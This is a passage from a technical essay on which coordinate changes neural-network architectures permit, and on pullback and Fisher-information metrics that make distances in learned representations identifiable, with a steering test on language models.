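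The tripling is still allowed in a ReLU layer because ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z), but a 45-degree rotation is not. The inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2) both give the activation (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs, as in the change from z₁ and z₂ to u and v, the activations are (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.12). No matrix B can map (1, 0) to both of these. The axes of a ReLU layer are therefore special, although cosines between activations are still arbitrary.

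An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues supports this. They counted how many axes in an image classifier matched a concept from a fixed list, then rotated the axes and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block, fewer axes matched after rotation. When they removed that ReLU and retrained the network, rotation no longer reduced the number of matches, although there were fewer matches even before rotation.

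In a transformer, layers read the residual stream through a normalisation step. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation does not change the root mean square, so, as *ARO* (2026) notes, one can rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's function.

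If the second coordinate is tripled before RMSNorm, no matrix applied afterward can compensate. Before the gains, RMSNorm turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1.41), with or without the tripling, so the compensating matrix would have to be the identity. But it turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) without the tripling and (0.45, 1.34) with it. The only linear changes that a matrix after RMSNorm can compensate for are rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale.

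RMSNorm's gains restrict the freedom further. If two coordinates have gains of 1 and 3, rotating them by 45 degrees would require a gain matrix with non-zero entries off the diagonal, which RMSNorm cannot store. Sweeney proves that if the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, only reordering and sign flips remain. Random reorderings and sign flips changed the outputs of several Llama and Qwen models only by rounding error. Merging the gains into the next weight matrices restores the full set of rotations.

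LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so the only transformations it allows are reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of the whole stream. But *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by merging the mean subtraction and the gains into neighbouring layers, which again permits rotations.

Attention heads have more freedom. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying a head's value weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant leaves the head's output unchanged. Since no nonlinearity separates the two matrices, the same holds for any invertible matrix and its inverse.

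| Where the researcher reads the activation | Linear changes the architecture permits, apart from overall scale | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reordering and positive rescaling of each unit | No |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with separate gains | Reordering and sign flips | Yes |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with merged gains | Rotations and reflections | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with separate gains | Reordering and one common sign flip | Yes |
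| Value vectors of an attention head | Any invertible matrix | No |

Cosines in the residual stream are therefore safer than Cain's experiments suggest, if the researcher measures them before normalisation. With gains of 1 and 3, the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 before RMSNorm and 0.32 after it. Merging the gains into the next layer changes the cosine after RMSNorm to 0.71 without affecting any prediction.

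The similarity measure should also depend on the layer. Cain recommends comparison methods such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), but Godfrey and colleagues note that the usual linear version is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Linear CKA suits the residual stream better than a ReLU layer, for which they designed a variant.

### Structure that needs no coordinates

A researcher can avoid fixing a chart by reporting only quantities that no reparameterisation changes. The strictest version allows any smooth invertible change of coordinates in every layer. If f is the map from one layer to the next, and a and b are the changes of coordinates in the two layers, the new map is b∘f∘a⁻¹. At any point, this multiplies the derivative matrix of f by an invertible matrix on each side. With suitable choices of a and b, the result can be any matrix of the same size and rank,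 so the rank is the only local structure that survives.

The rank can still be informative. If a map between two layers of 512 units has a derivative of rank 22 throughout a region, the next layer receives only 22 independent quantities there. Smooth changes of coordinates also preserve topology. For example, the inputs that produce a given output may form a line or a closed loop, and no such change turns one into the other.

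Treating all coordinates as equally valid discards too much for most purposes. Some choice of coordinates always makes the maps between layers sparse, so finding a sparse description is not evidence about the network. A researcher who considers sparsity meaningful has to restrict the allowed coordinates.

The architecture is one source of restrictions, but the argument from ReLU rules out only linear changes of axes. Networks with redundant units also have extra freedom in their weights. If two units always have the same activation, for instance, the next layer can divide its weights between them in any proportion without changing the output. Trained networks often tolerate heavy pruning, so many may have nearly redundant units.

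The data can also supply structure, such as the order of tokens or the positions of pixels. But this structure does little to determine the axes within one token's activation, because the first linear layer mixes the input's coordinates. One can also reject any coordinate system that would change drastically after a small weight change that barely affects the network's behaviour.

### Measuring distance through the decoder

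Distances also become meaningful if we measure them outside the latent space. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the decoder g at z. A small step dz in latent space changes the activation by J dz, and the squared length of that change is

|J dz|² = dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz

The matrix M = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. The length of a latent path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

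Now change the coordinates to z′ = h(z), where h has derivative matrix H. The new decoder is g∘h⁻¹, with derivative JH⁻¹, and the same step is now dz′ = H dz. The activation therefore changes by

(JH⁻¹)(H dz) = J dz

exactly as before, so all lengths and distances stay the same. In the two-unit layer, a unit step of sentiment changes the activation by (2, 1), which has length 2.24. In the rotated chart, that step is 0.71 along both u and v, and its squared length is 9 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 5, which again gives 2.24. The twist doesn't change the result either. The points with sentiment 1 and 2 and formality 0 are 1 apart in the original chart and 1.86 apart in the twisted one, but their pullback distance is 2.24 in both.

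Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) turn this calculation into an identifiability theorem in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. They keep the earlier premises that decoders are injective and share the same set of outputs, and also assume a compact latent space and smooth decoders whose derivative matrices have full column rank. If two such models fit the data equally well, the map between their latent spaces preserves lengths, angles, volumes and curvature under the pullback metric. They also prove that straight-line distances in latent space are identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface without intrinsic curvature.

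To test the theorem, they trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. One experiment used three classes of handwritten digits and an injective decoder with two latent dimensions. The other used photographs of faces and an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions, whose decoder need not be injective. In both, pullback distances varied less between runs, relative to their average, than straight-line distances did.

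The reported p-values of 1.00 are not evidence that pullback distances vary less, because that was the null hypothesis. The t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33 are more informative, although the 100 pairs are not independent because they come from the same models. Some variation between runs is expected, since separately trained models fit the data only approximately equally well.

A researcher cannot tell from stable distances which axes to name. In the two-unit layer, a researcher can use M to compute the angle between the sentiment and formality directions only if they already know those directions. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their approach provides no special coordinate system and so does not readily separate independent factors. Their approach also requires that latent dimensions not outnumber observed ones, which rules out SAEs with more atoms than the layer has units.

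### Measuring distance by the network's predictions

The pullback metric removes the freedom in the latent space, but it depends on how we measure distance in activation space. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf, 2021) gives the general formula M = JᵀSJ, where S is the metric on the space of observations. Researchers usually set S to the identity. If we multiply the network's activations by D and fit the decoder again, J becomes DJ and the metric becomes JᵀDᵀDJ. For example, tripling the second unit of the two-unit layer lengthens a unit step of sentiment from 2.24 to 3.61 and a unit step of formality from 2.24 to 6.08.

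A metric based on the network's output does not have this problem. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, measure a latent step by how much it changes the probability distribution that the decoder produces. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that this is the natural geometry for representations that define softmax probabilities. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend it to the intermediate layers of language models. For a small change δ in the activation, the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after is approximately

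½ δᵀGδ, with G = KᵀFK

Here K contains the derivatives of the last hidden layer with respect to the activation, and F is the covariance of the readout's weight vectors under the predicted token probabilities. Multiplying the activations by D turns δ into Dδ and G into D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹, so δᵀGδ stays the same. Using G in place of S gives a latent metric, JᵀGJ, that gives the same lengths under both kinds of freedom.

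The softmax example with three labels illustrates the invariance. For an input with sentiment 1 and formality 2, the entry of F for formality is 0.223, so raising formality by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0011. If we triple the formality coordinate and divide the readout weights by 3, the same step has size 0.3, the entry falls to 0.0247, and the KL divergence is still about 0.0011.

The approximation works well for small steps in real models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports ratios of measured to predicted change from 0.95 to 1.22 across 99 cases from 11 models. Picozzi also ranked pairs of contexts by distance in each of ten models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between models when the distances came from next-token distributions, and 0.62 when they came from middle-layer activations.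 But all the models learned to predict similar text, so their outputs should agree to some extent even if their internal workings differ.

In a more practical test, based on steering, Wang and colleagues used G to find the change in activation that would produce a given shift in verb form, such as from "run" to "runs", with the least effect on unrelated tokens. When they replaced G with the identity, the effect on unrelated tokens was typically 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The tests covered only three kinds of verb inflection, and the figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers.

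The calculation also needs the inverse of G, which may not exist because some directions have no effect on the prediction. They add a small multiple of the identity to G to solve this, but that makes the answer depend on the coordinates again. Picozzi found that the steering direction stayed the same after a change of coordinates if the added matrix changed with them, but shifted substantially if the added matrix was reset to the identity. The problem is less serious in the residual stream, because the rotations and reflections that the architecture permits leave the identity unchanged.

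A direction with no effect on the next-token prediction has length zero under G. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) explains that the metric cannot distinguish nearby activations that differ only in such a direction. The network may still use the difference later, for example if it stores the tone of a sentence to help choose a later word. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure the effect on later predictions as well.
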